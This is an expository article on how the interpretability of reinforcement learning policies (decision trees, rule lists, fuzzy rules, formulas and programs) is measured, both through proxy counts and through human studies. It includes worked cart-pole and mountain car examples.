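# Measuring the interpretability of reinforcement learning policies with proxies and with human studies

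## Policies, interpretability and the kinds of evaluation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action, and its environment returns a new state and a number (the reward) that scores the result. The function that chooses an action from the current state is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, which typically contains thousands of numbers and shows no visible reason for any particular action. Some researchers therefore write policies in forms that a person might read, such as a small decision tree or a one-line formula, so that people can inspect them before using them to run a plant or steer a car. These researchers need evidence that people can read the policies, but the field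 has no settled way to provide it. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) lists as an open problem the lack of a good metric for deciding which of two models is more interpretable.

The agent faces a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) and a reward function. The agent does not know the transition and reward functions in advance. It looks for a policy π that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A policy may return a single action for each state, or a probability for each action. Some algorithms learn a Q-function instead of learning π directly. The Q-function estimates the reward that will follow from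 taking a given action in a given state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To work out that action by hand, a person has to compute all the estimates and compare them.

A small task called cart-pole appears often in this literature. A cart on a straight track carries a pole on a hinge, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. The agent usually has two actions, push left and push right. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods* (2018) ends an attempt when the pole has fallen too far to recover or after 200 time steps. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018) uses a harder version, in which the pole may start at any angle and the policy may apply any force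 between −30 and +30 newtons.

### The forms a policy can take

In a decision tree, each inner node compares one state variable with a threshold. The reader follows the left or right branch at each node until reaching a leaf, which gives the action. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) shows such a tree for cart-pole. One path through it amounts to pushing left if the pole is turning left and already leans left.

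A rule list puts the conditions in order, and the reader goes down the list until one holds. A list for cart-pole might begin "if the pole leans far to the left, push left; otherwise, if it is swinging fast to the right, push right". A rule can also combine several variables. *EVOTER* (2022), which presents a method for evolving sets of rules, includes a cart-pole rule that compares a weighted combination of variables, so its boundary is a slanting line through the state space. A four-level decision tree could only approximate that line in steps.

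Fuzzy rules soften the condition. They have the form "IF s is m THEN o", where m gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the state s fits the condition, and o is a number. In the version that Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, use, every rule contributes to every action in proportion to its fit:

π(s) = tanh( α · Σ mᵢ(s)oᵢ / Σ mᵢ(s) )

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the output between −1 and 1, and α sets how steeply it changes. Suppose one rule is "if the pole leans left, push left (−1)", another is "if the pole leans right, push right (+1)", and the current state fits them to degrees 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average is −0.6, and with α = 1 the policy returns about −0.54, a moderate push to the left. A reader who wants the exact action has to do arithmetic with all the rules, even though each one looks like a plain sentence. By default,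 each rule also has a centre and a width for every state variable, plus its output, so a cart-pole rule contains nine numbers. Hein and colleagues concede that such rules tend to become unreadable when the state has many variables.

An equation-based policy computes the action from the state variables with an algebraic formula. *CDT* (2020), a paper on a variant of decision trees, gives a hand-made example for cart-pole that pushes right if 3θ + θ̇ > 0 and left otherwise. When the action is a force rather than a choice between two pushes, the linear version is a = −Ks, a weighted sum of the state variables with the weights in K. Industry has long relied on controllers of roughly this kind. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which found that 97% of the regulatory ones had the proportional-integral-derivative form,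 a weighted sum of the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The survey is good evidence that engineers accept such formulas, but weaker evidence that they could read an unfamiliar one from a learning algorithm.

Programs can mix conditions and formulas. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) write policies in a high-level programming language made for the task, and search for a program that behaves much like a trained neural network. They tested this on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where a line of a program might be "if the car is near the middle of the track, accelerate; otherwise steer back towards it".

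The usual point of comparison is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward neural network. One with two hidden layers also fits on a line:

π(s) = W₃ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The formula is short, but each W stands for a table of numbers. Vos and Verwer use a standard network with two layers of 64 neurons. For cart-pole, which has four inputs and two outputs, this network has 4,610 weights and biases, and it uses all of them to compute each action.

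Replacing a neural network policy with a decision tree sometimes lowers performance a lot and sometimes not at all. On cart-pole, the trees that Vos and Verwer trained directly scored 493.75 on average, against 492.62 for a network trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. On a pendulum task with two actions, the same tree method scored −628 and the network −149, where scores closer to zero are better. An engineer who accepts a loss of that size in exchange for readability has reason to ask how readable the tree is.

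### Readable policies and explanations added afterwards

An engineer can use a decision tree fitted to a trained network's actions in two ways. The engineer can discard the network and let the tree run the system, or leave the network in charge and use the tree to explain what the network does. Glanois and colleagues draw their main distinction between these two cases. They use "interpretability" for a passive quality of the model itself and "explainability" for a further procedure, usually applied after training, that offers insight into a model that remains opaque.

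What to measure depends on how a decision tree derived from a network will be used. If the tree runs the system, it must perform well but doesn't have to match the network. A tree used as an explanation must match the network closely, and Glanois and colleagues warn that the match may hold only in a restricted part of the state space.

Explanations of a network can also be wrong. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in their call for a workshop, *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, mention that many such explanations lack faithfulness. They add that the common heatmap, which marks the parts of an input that mattered for a decision, does not indicate why those parts mattered. When the policy is a tree, this problem disappears because the tree is itself the decision process. A person may still be unable to follow the tree, however. That question is the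 subject here, and explanations of networks matter only for comparison.

A readable form is of little use if the variables in it mean nothing to the reader. In cart-pole, variables such as angle and velocity have plain physical meanings. Because the pixels of a video game lack such meanings, Kohler and colleagues want policies for these games to refer to the objects in the image.

### Simulatability

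"Readable" is imprecise. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a stricter notion, simulatability, which later writers on reinforcement learning adopted. According to Lipton, a person fully understands a model if they can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.

Lipton noticed that this covers two kinds of effort, which differ in decision trees. The effort of working out a single output depends on the length of the path from the top node to a leaf, while the effort of understanding the whole model depends on the total number of nodes. A balanced tree of depth 4 contains 15 comparisons, and the reader makes 4 of them to find an action. At depth 10, the reader makes only 10 comparisons per action, but the tree contains 1,023. Someone checking why the cart just moved left can still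 follow the deeper tree easily, but an inspector who wants to be sure that no branch contains a dangerous action has about seventy times as much to read. For the rule 3θ + θ̇ > 0, the two efforts are nearly the same because every term is used to compute every action. The same is true of the MLP, though both efforts are far greater.

Lipton does not specify how much time is "reasonable". He grants that the word is subjective, but suggests that the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since the 4 comparisons of the small tree and the 4,480 multiplications of Vos and Verwer's network differ by only about three orders of magnitude.

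Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Glanois and colleagues agree that no model class is inherently simulatable, but their overview of methods labels decision trees "simulatable" and formulas, fuzzy controllers, logic rules and programs only "decomposable", Lipton's word for a model whose parts each make intuitive sense. By Lipton's definition, the one-line cart-pole formula is as simulatable as any tree, and a tree with a thousand nodes is hardly simulatable as a whole, so the labels can at best describe typical models of each kind.

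Judgements of interpretability made without testing readers also conflict. Vos and Verwer hold that trees with linear models in their leaves are difficult to interpret. Glanois and colleagues consider a similar design, a tree whose leaves hold small parametric policies, and call it interpretable because a reader can interpret the parameters directly.

Lipton wrote about supervised learning, where a model's task ends once it makes a prediction, and he expressly set reinforcement learning aside. A cart-pole policy, by contrast, acts up to 200 times in one attempt, and each push changes the state that determines the next one. A person who can work out any single action, or who has read the entire tree, still cannot tell where the cart will be after fifty steps without also knowing how the cart and pole move. Simulatability in either sense therefore concerns what the policy does in a given state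 rather than how the agent behaves over time. Kohler and colleagues describe simulatability as the time a human needs to compute a model's output, which covers only the effort of working out a single action. They knew of no work that had quantified interpretability specifically for reinforcement learning tasks.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained to a person in terms they understand. They classify evaluations by how much an experiment involves people and their real tasks.

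In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their actual work, or a shortened version of it, with the model. The experimenter records whether they do it better, such as whether doctors diagnose more accurately or auditors find more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. This method provides the most direct evidence available, but it requires experts' time and careful experimental design.

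Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can take part. The pool grows and the cost falls. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three example tasks:

- Binary forced choice. The participant sees two explanations and picks the better one.
- Forward simulation. The participant receives an explanation and an input, and has to give the model's output.
- Counterfactual simulation. The participant receives an explanation, an input and the output, and has to state what must change for the model to produce a different output.

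A readable policy serves as its own explanation. For example, the rule might be "if 3θ + θ̇ > 0, push right; otherwise push left", and the pole might lean slightly left (θ = −0.05) while swinging right (θ̇ = 0.20). The sum is 0.05, so the correct answer in forward simulation is "push right". This is correct even if pushing right is a poor move, because the task tests whether the participant understands the policy, not whether the policy is good. A counterfactual question about the same state might be how slowly the pole would have to swing right for the policy to push left, and the answer is 0.15 or less. Forced choice has no such correct answer because it records which version participants prefer, and they may prefer a policy they cannot work through.

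Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal quantity as a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of variables in a formula, and computes it from the policy. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and it gives an algorithm a measure to optimise. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such evaluations most appropriate once the model class or the regularizer (a penalty that pushes the learning algorithm towards simpler models) has been validated, for instance in human-grounded experiments. Their examples include showing that a new method improves the performance of a type of model already proven interpretable, or that it yields sparser models than its rivals. In each case they add in brackets that the human experiments must have been run first.

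They also allow proxies in three cases where the justification is weaker. Experiments with people take time, money and approval from an ethics board, which a machine learning researcher may not be able to get. A method may not be mature enough to be worth testing on people, and some experiments would be unethical. These are sensible reasons not to run a study, but they don't make the proxy more accurate. The second reason is also too broad, since almost any new method for learning policies could be called immature.

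Much of the work on readable policies assumes that a class of models is interpretable instead of testing this with people. Hein and colleagues state that they evaluate interpretability through a quantifiable proxy. They first claim that a class such as fuzzy rules or algebraic equations is interpretable, and then develop algorithms that optimise within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already described this practice, and remarked that it rests largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They give such intuitions some credit, because the people who have them are human and so belong to the right group of test subjects. But intuition is not enough to determine whether all models in a class are equally interpretable, or how to compare models that are simple in different ways. To answer those questions, they propose experiments on specific factors, such as the number of "cognitive chunks"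 in an explanation, and a large matrix of results by task and method.

A second principle of Doshi-Velez and Kim is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to optimise a given model class better may rely on functional measures alone, but one that claims to help in a particular application needs an experiment in that application or on a closely related task. Vos and Verwer meet this standard for their principal claim, that they have a better way to train trees of at most 16 leaves, because the trees' scores test it directly. They say they limit the trees' size "to maintain interpretability", which is a claim about readers, but they report no experiment to show that people can follow 16 leaves and not 32. Hein and colleagues go further and argue that industrial experts are more likely to deploy a controller they can understand. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard,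 that claim needs a study with plant engineers.

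## Counting the parts: formula complexity, sparsity, feature count and tree size

The simplest functionally grounded evaluations count the parts of a policy, such as the symbols in a formula, the conditions in a rule list, or the variables or leaves in a tree. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one part and how much each part should add to the total.

### The weighted node count

Genetic programming is a search method that keeps a population of candidate formulas, discards poor ones and makes new ones by swapping pieces between the survivors. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used it to find equation-based policies and called their method GPRL, for genetic programming for reinforcement learning. The program stores each formula as a branching diagram with operations at the inner nodes and variables and constants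 at the ends. For 3θ + θ̇, the plus sign sits at the top, with θ̇ on one side and a multiplication sign joining 3 and θ on the other. The weighted node count adds a fixed cost for every node:

| Part of the formula | Cost |
|---|---|
| Variable | 1 |
| Constant | 1 |
| Plus, minus, times | 1 |
| Division | 2 |
| Logical "and", logical "or" | 4 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, absolute value | 4 |
| "If" | 5 |

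The formula 3θ + θ̇ therefore scores 5, for two variables, one constant, one multiplication and one addition.

Hein and colleagues adopted these weights from Eureqa, a commercial program that fits formulas to data. They report no experiment testing whether people find a division twice as hard to read as an addition. They treat the weights as a starting point, and suggest that the domain experts who will receive the policies can decide beforehand which operations they find acceptable. For example, an engineer who works daily with actuators that saturate might give the hyperbolic tangent a lower weight. Changing the weights is reasonable for one plant, but scores computed with different weights are not comparable.

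The published table also lists no complexity value for < or >, although the search may use both, so nobody can fully score a policy that contains a comparison. The hand-made cart-pole rule "if 3θ + θ̇ > 0, push right; otherwise push left" scores 13 without the comparison sign: 5 for the sum, 1 for the zero, 5 for the "if" and 2 for the two actions.

### Two cart-pole formulas worked by hand

In their 2020 paper, Hein and colleagues print two policies that GPRL found. The first balances a simulated cart-pole, where ρ and ρ̇ are the cart's position and velocity:

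a = 6.98θ + 2θ̇ + ρ + 0.94ρ̇

The second balances a physical cart-pole that they built from inexpensive sensors. The subscripts give the time step, so that t−9 means nine steps ago:

a = 25θₜ − θₜ₋₉ / (0.65 + θ̇ₜ₋₈) + ρₜ₋₇ + ρ̇ₜ₋₁

For comparison, Hein and colleagues also give the formula that the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control engineering method, produces for the simulated cart-pole: a = 38.8θ + 10.1θ̇ + 2.8ρ + 3.9ρ̇. The scores below are hand calculations from the published weights and do not appear in their paper.

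| Formula | Variables | Constants | Plus, minus, times | Division | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRL, simulated cart-pole | 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| GPRL, physical cart-pole | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 14 |
| Linear quadratic regulator | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 15 |

Few engineers would call the formula with the fraction simpler than the textbook controller, although it is simpler by this measure. In a linear formula, each variable has a fixed effect: one more unit of θ always adds 6.98 to the force. In the formula for the physical cart-pole, the effect of the old angle θₜ₋₉ depends on how fast the pole was turning one step later. When that velocity is 0, the fraction subtracts about 1.5 times the old angle. At −0.60 it subtracts 20 times the angle, at −0.65 it is undefined, and at −0.70 it adds 20 times the angle.

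A reader can't tell from the formula whether the pole ever turns that fast. Hein and colleagues compute the velocity as the change in angle from one time step to the next, so if the angle is in radians, the denominator probably stays close to 0.65. The fraction then does little more than subtract a multiple of an old angle, and the formula is easier to understand than it looks. But a reader needs to know the range of the velocity to see this, and no node in the formula represents that knowledge.

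The time steps add nothing to the score either. A person working out the force by hand needs a record of the last nine steps and has to look up five values from five different moments, but θₜ₋₉ counts as 1, the same as θₜ.

The ranking also depends heavily on the weight for division. If division had a weight of 4, as the hyperbolic tangent does, the formula for the physical cart-pole would score 16 and rank below the textbook controller. Without a test on readers, there is no reason to prefer one weight to the other.

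Equivalent formulas can also receive different scores. The expression a(b + c) has three variables, one multiplication and one addition, so it scores 5. Its expanded form, ab + ac, has four variable nodes, two multiplications and one addition, so it scores 7. Hein and colleagues note that a complexity measure can look at either the structure of a formula or the function it computes, and they chose structure. Their program does simplify some of the better formulas as it runs, for example by replacing the sum of two constants with a single constant.

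A change of units has a similar effect. If the force is measured in units 2.8 times as large, every weight in the textbook controller shrinks by a factor of 2.8. The weight on ρ becomes 1 and can be left out, so the score falls from 15 to 13. The controller then ties with the GPRL formula, which has the same four variables and the same form. A two-point difference between formulas can thus come entirely from how they are written.

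### How a count enters the search

A researcher can compute a complexity score after training, but most work on readable policies uses it during training. Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2021), in *A Genetic Fuzzy System for Interpretable and Parsimonious Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe three options for methods that evolve complete policies. The designer can cap the size of the candidates, subtract a complexity penalty from their performance score, or treat performance and complexity as separate objectives.

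GPRL caps complexity and also treats it as a separate objective from reward. It rejects formulas that score above 100 for complexity, ranks the others by reward alone, and keeps the best formula it has found at each complexity score. These formulas form a Pareto front, from which an expert picks one after seeing how much performance improves with each extra point of complexity. Hein and colleagues repeated the search ten times on each task. On cart-pole, formulas with a complexity score below 5 performed much worse than a neural network. From 13 upwards, the median penalty (the accumulated negative reward) was 27.5 or less, against 27.1 for the network. These figures come from the learned model of the cart-pole used in the search. On the true dynamics, the median formula beat the network from a score of 11 upwards, which Hein and colleagues attribute to the network having exploited errors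 in the learned model.

In a second task, mountain car, the policy must drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. A formula with a score of 1 was enough to reach the top. The formula is a single variable, the car's velocity, so the car pushes in whatever direction it is already moving. Formulas that scored 5 or more reached the top in fewer steps.

With a front of this kind, nobody has to decide in advance how much reward to give up for a simpler formula. The front also reduces the problem of equivalent forms within one search, because ab + ac performs no better than a(b + c) and has a higher complexity score. The problem remains when comparing formulas from different programs. If the complexity weights are wrong for the reader, the front shows the wrong trade-off even when the search works well.

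Hein and colleagues score neural networks on the same scale. Their mountain car network, with two layers of 10 neurons, scores 1,581, the cart-pole network 2,471 and the network for a simulated industrial plant 43,617. These scores somewhat overstate the difference between networks and formulas, because a result that ten neurons use has to appear ten times in a branching diagram. If each neuron's output had a name and appeared once, the mountain car network would score about 620 with the same complexity weights. That is still far higher than any formula on the front, but the factor of more than a hundred between formula and network partly reflects the notation.

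### Penalising conditions in a rule list

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, subtract the complexity of a policy from its reward. Their policies are rule lists with a default action at the end. The condition of each rule consists of one or more predicates, comparisons of a single state variable with a threshold, which must all hold. An evolutionary search maximises

fitness = mean return over several episodes − λ × total number of predicates

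The coefficient λ sets how much a predicate must raise the mean return to improve a policy's fitness. With λ = 1, a cart-pole policy with two predicates and a return of 500 has a fitness of 498, and a third predicate increases fitness only if it raises the mean return by more than 1. The right λ therefore depends on the task, because a value that hardly matters when returns are in the thousands would remove almost every rule when they lie between 0 and 1. Shahnazari and colleagues do not state the value they used, so it is hard to judge how strongly the penalty shaped their results. Their program also keeps an archive of the best policies it finds, sorted by number of rules and average threshold, so a user can still choose among policies of different lengths.

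The policies they print give a good opportunity to check what the number of predicates measures. For mountain car, the best policy has five rules and seven predicates:

1. If velocity > 0.00, push right.
2. If position > 0.30, position < 0.60 and velocity > −0.07, push left.
3. If position > 0.30, push right.
4. If position < 0.60, push left.
5. If velocity > −0.03, push right.

Otherwise, push left.

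A car that reaches rule 4 must be at 0.30 or below, because otherwise rule 3 would have applied. That is below 0.60, so rule 4 always applies and rule 5 is never used. Without rules 4 and 5, the default action still pushes the car left in these states. The shortened policy has five predicates and takes the same action as before in every state.

A reader who knows the task can simplify the policy further. Bishop and colleagues give the position range as −1.2 to 0.5 and the velocity range as −0.07 to 0.07. Rule 2 therefore applies to every car past position 0.30 that rule 1 does not cover, except one rolling left at exactly top speed. Apart from that case, the whole policy is equivalent to "if the car is moving right, push right; otherwise push left". This version has one predicate instead of seven and expresses the same idea as the GPRL formula that scores 1.

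The policy for Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing its tip above a given height, also has seven predicates. One rule contains the same predicate twice, and the last rule leads to the same action as the default. Removing the duplicate predicate and the last rule leaves four predicates and doesn't change any of the policy's actions.

The superfluous predicates lowered the fitness without improving performance, so the penalty should have eliminated them. But the search on mountain car ended after seven generations and may not have had time to find the shorter version. A complexity penalty can favour only the simple policies that the search tries. The predicate count of a finished policy therefore reflects how thoroughly someone simplified it as much as how complicated its behaviour is.

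Even a short rule can be misread. The cart-pole policy in the paper has only two predicates, and it pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30. Shahnazari and colleagues make a small slip in explaining that it acts when the angular velocity is positive. It can also push right when the pole is turning slowly the other way, at any angular velocity between −0.30 and 0.

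Their performance figures also need some caution because several come from a single or "typical" run. The mountain car policy has a reported mean return of −88.7. Bishop and colleagues computed about −96 for a nearly optimal policy on the same task, averaged over 30 starting positions, so favourable starts probably explain part of the difference.

### Counting decision points

Bishop and colleagues count "decision points", which avoids part of the problem with equivalent forms. Their fuzzy rules describe each variable with labels such as "far left", "left", "right" and "far right", and a rule may allow several labels for the same variable. For each rule, they multiply together the number of labels allowed for each variable, then add the products across all rules.

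The best policy found for mountain car has three rules. One pushes right if the velocity is high and the position is far left, left or far right. Its three position labels and one velocity label make 3 × 1 = 3 decision points. The other two rules each allow one label per variable and add 1, for a total of 5. Over thirty runs of the search, performance improved up to 5 decision points and not beyond. The best policy scored −96.17, almost exactly the same as the nearly optimal policy.

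Splitting the three-label rule into three separate rules leaves the total at 5, whereas a plain count of rules would rise from three to five. But this way of counting makes general rules look complicated. A rule that ignores position ("if the velocity is high, push right") allows all four position labels and counts 4, while the longer rule "if the position is left and the velocity is high, push right" counts 1. Most readers would probably find the first rule easier. The total also leaves out the numbers that define the labels. The best policy has four labels for each of its two variables, and eight numbers fix where they begin and end. Without those numbers, a reader cannot tell whether a given car is "left" or "far left", and so cannot work out the action.

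### Features and non-zero weights

Two common counts for a linear policy a = −Ks are the number of state variables (features) it uses and the number of non-zero weights in K. A policy with few non-zero weights is called sparse. The two counts are equal when the policy computes only one action, but they can differ when it computes several. For example, a policy that sets three actions, each from two variables, has six non-zero weights but uses anywhere from two to six features, depending on how much the three pairs overlap.

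A penalty on the number of non-zero weights is awkward to use during training because the number changes in jumps. Learning algorithms that adjust weights gradually often penalise the sum of the absolute weights instead, which pushes the less useful weights to zero. Genetic programming doesn't have this problem because a variable either occurs in the formula or doesn't.

Removing a feature may reduce performance. In their comparison of methods on cart-pole, Hein and colleagues show a pair of fuzzy rules that uses three of the four variables and has a penalty of 3.30, compared with 2.72 for a pair that uses all four. Different search methods produced the two pairs, so the missing variable may not explain the whole difference.

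Both counts ignore the size of a weight. A variable with a weight of 0.001 adds as much to either count as one with a weight of 38.8, even if a reader could safely ignore the first. A reader can't tell from a weight's size alone whether it is negligible, because the size depends on the variable's units. A cart's position needs a weight a thousand times smaller when measured in millimetres than in metres.

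The feature count also depends on what counts as a feature. The formula for the physical cart-pole can draw on 50 inputs, which are five physical quantities at ten moments each. It selects five of these inputs, two of which are the pole's angle at different times. It therefore uses 5 of 50 features if we count inputs, but 4 of 5 if we count physical quantities.

Unfamiliar features are a more serious problem. Anyone can define a new variable z = 3θ + θ̇ and write the cart-pole rule as "if z > 0, push right". This version has one feature and one predicate, but a reader who doesn't know what z stands for can't tell when the policy pushes right. The policies that Hein and colleagues found for the simulated industrial plant have a milder form of this problem. The program standardizes each of the plant's readings before it enters the formula. For the control variable "shift", it subtracts the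 mean, 49.45, and divides by the standard deviation, 29.22. The standardized variable has a complexity of 1, but written out in the plant's own units, (shift − 49.45) / 29.22 has a complexity of 6. An engineer who thinks in the original units has to convert every variable, unless someone first works the constants into the rest of the formula.

### The size of a decision tree

A decision tree's size can mean its number of leaves, its number of comparisons or its depth. A tree always has one more leaf than it has comparisons, so either count determines the other. Depth gives only a range for these counts, since a tree of depth 10 can have anywhere from 11 to 1,024 leaves.

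Researchers usually cap tree size. Vos and Verwer used a cap of 16 leaves in their main comparison, but they also varied it to see how small a tree could get before its performance dropped. Taking the best of six training runs at each size, they found that trees were nearly optimal with 4 leaves for cart-pole, 8 for a small grid maze and 16 for the pendulum task. For a harder cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down, they report 64 leaves in the text but at least 128 in the figure caption.

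The pendulum results show how difficult it is to measure the performance lost by keeping a tree small. The directly trained trees scored −628 and the network scored −149, but an older method called VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network, reached −207 under the same size cap. Most of the loss therefore came from the training method, not the size of the tree. Any such gap is an upper limit on the loss due to size, because a better search might find a better tree of the same size.

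Polenciuc (2025), in *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports much larger losses on harder tasks. The trees learn only from recorded data to control simulated robots that run, hop or walk. The nine tasks combine three robots with three sets of recordings. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 correspond to a low and a high reference return for the task. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, too many for anyone to read as a whole, averaged 76.8.

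| Size of the single tree | Polenciuc's description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth up to 3, or up to 8 leaves | Fully human-auditable | 8.0 |
| Depth up to 5, or up to 32 leaves | Cognitively tractable | 10.7 |
| Depth up to 20 and up to 1,024 leaves | Transparent but hard to audit | 29.3 |
| Depth up to 30, any number of leaves | Maximal capacity | 63.6 |

Part of the reason is that each leaf contains one fixed action. A tree with 8 leaves can produce only 8 combinations of forces at the robot's joints, whereas cart-pole has only two actions to choose from. This can't be the full explanation, because Polenciuc also trained a separate tree for each joint, which allows far more combinations, and the smallest of these averaged just 4.3. At the third size, separate trees did better than single ones, with 38.1 against 29.3. But the cap of 1,024 leaves appears to apply to each tree, so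 a robot with six joints could have up to six times as many leaves in total. Separate trees therefore leave less to read when checking one joint but more when checking the whole robot.

The loss on these tasks is probably real, since it is very large and appears with both kinds of tree, though it may be specific to this way of learning from recordings. The descriptions in the table are less well supported, because Polenciuc takes the limits from the literature on interpretable models and did not test whether people can audit 8 leaves or follow 32. Vos and Verwer, who set their cap at 16, show a 29-node tree for the harder cart-pole and say it may be too large to interpret completely. By Polenciuc's limits, a tree of about that size could still be cognitively tractable.

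As with formulas and rule lists, two trees of different sizes can represent the same policy. If both leaves below a comparison contain the same action, the comparison has no effect. Vos and Verwer replace such a comparison and its leaves with a single leaf after training, and do the same for VIPER's trees, so they treat both methods fairly in this respect. Without this step, a study would report larger trees for identical behaviour.

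The number of leaves also includes parts of the tree that a given decision does not use. In the 4-leaf tree for cart-pole, every decision uses two of the three comparisons. In the tree for the harder cart-pole, the first comparisons test whether the cart is far to the left or far to the right, and the branches below them matter only when it has strayed from the centre. The count is therefore more useful to someone who has to inspect the whole tree than to someone who wants to explain one push near the centre.

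The number of leaves can overstate the effort even for the inspector, because it counts similar branches in full. Vos and Verwer point out that the branches for the far left and the far right mirror each other, so a reader who understands one largely understands the other. The left and right halves of the 4-leaf tree are also nearly the same, and Vos and Verwer interpret them together.

A tree can be hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to its size. The trees in Polenciuc's thesis take an extra input, the reward the robot is still supposed to collect, which changes at every step. In one test on the hopping robot, the same tree scored 113.5 with an initial target of 0.90 and 58.6 with a target of 0.85. To explain one of its actions, a person has to reconstruct all the rewards the robot has received up to that moment. That tree was very large, but an 8-leaf tree with the same input would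 require the same reconstruction.

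## Timing and sizing a policy written as a program

Leaves and symbols are different units, so counting them can't show whether a decision tree with 16 leaves is easier to read than a formula with a complexity score of 16. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed measuring policies of every class in seconds and bytes instead. They write each policy as a plain Python program, run it, and record how long it takes to choose an action and how much space it takes up. They tested no participants but claim that their method leads to "similar conclusions as user studies".

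### Copying neural networks into smaller policies

The comparison required many policies of different classes for the same tasks. Decision trees are often hard to train from scratch, as Kohler, Akrour and Preux noted in a 2026 paper on training them. Kohler and colleagues therefore started with neural networks that already performed well and fitted smaller models to copy them, a procedure called distillation.

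In the simplest form of distillation, the researcher runs the network on the task, records each state and the network's action, and fits a tree or a linear model that predicts the action from the state. The copy is rarely perfect, and its mistakes add up. For example, once a copied cart-pole policy lets the pole lean further than the network ever did, it reaches states that aren't in the recordings.

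The DAgger algorithm deals with this problem by letting the copy control the task for a while. The researcher then looks up what the network would have done in the states the copy reached, adds these actions to the data and fits the copy again. A variant, Q-DAgger, gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. For example, an error matters little when the pole is upright and still, because either push will do. VIPER, the tree-training method that Vos and Verwer used for comparison, uses Q-DAgger.

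Kohler and colleagues distilled the networks into 15 baseline classes, made up of linear policies and several sizes each of decision trees, oblique trees and small MLPs. An oblique tree is a decision tree whose comparisons can combine several variables, as in 3θ + θ̇ > 0. The tasks range from small control problems, such as mountain car, to robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and Atari video games. The Atari games are object-centric, meaning the policy receives the positions of objects on the screen instead of pixels. The study produced about 40,000 policies in total.

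The method of measurement doesn't require distillation, so a researcher could also apply it to a policy produced by genetic programming or written by hand. But distillation affects the performance figures, because a tree that scores badly may be a poor copy of the policy it was distilled from.

### Unfolding

Timing these policies as ordinary software gives misleading results. A machine learning library stores a tree or a network as an object, and the user calls a general function to get an action from it. Much of the running time goes into checking the input and starting the function, which takes about as long for a small model as for a large one. The library may also carry out many multiplications at once, so a layer of 16 neurons can be almost as fast as a layer of 4. Kohler and colleagues found that policies of very different sizes gave similar measurements in this form.

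Their solution is unfolding. They rewrite each policy as a Python program that carries out every operation separately and in sequence, without matrix operations or library calls. A tree becomes nested "if" statements, and a network becomes a long series of sums. Their example is a linear policy for mountain car, in a version of the task that also allows the car not to push at all. With descriptive names for the variables and actions, the program amounts to this:

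```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054

best, action = left, "push left"
if coast > best:
    best, action = coast, "no push"
if right > best:
    best, action = right, "push right"
```

The policy computes a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and is moving right at 0.02. The scores are about −0.53 for pushing left, −0.08 for not pushing and 0.60 for pushing right, so the policy pushes right. This calculation takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

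A person who can do this calculation may still misjudge the policy. Velocity can change the score for pushing left by at most about 2.2, because it never exceeds 0.07, and position can change it by about 1.2. Yet the weight of 30.830 makes velocity look about thirty times as important as position. To find out when the car stops pushing, a reader also has to subtract the third line of the program from the second and solve for the velocity. At position 0.3, on the slope up to the goal, the car stops pushing once it moves right faster than about 0.036. This is sensible, since a car at that speed has little need of another push, but running time and program size don't measure how hard this behavior is to discover.

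The program is also longer than it needs to be. Only the differences between the scores matter, so we can subtract the first line from all three without changing any action:

```
left  = 0
coast = -1.174*position + 53.422*velocity - 1.205
right = -1.732*position + 39.067*velocity - 0.521
```

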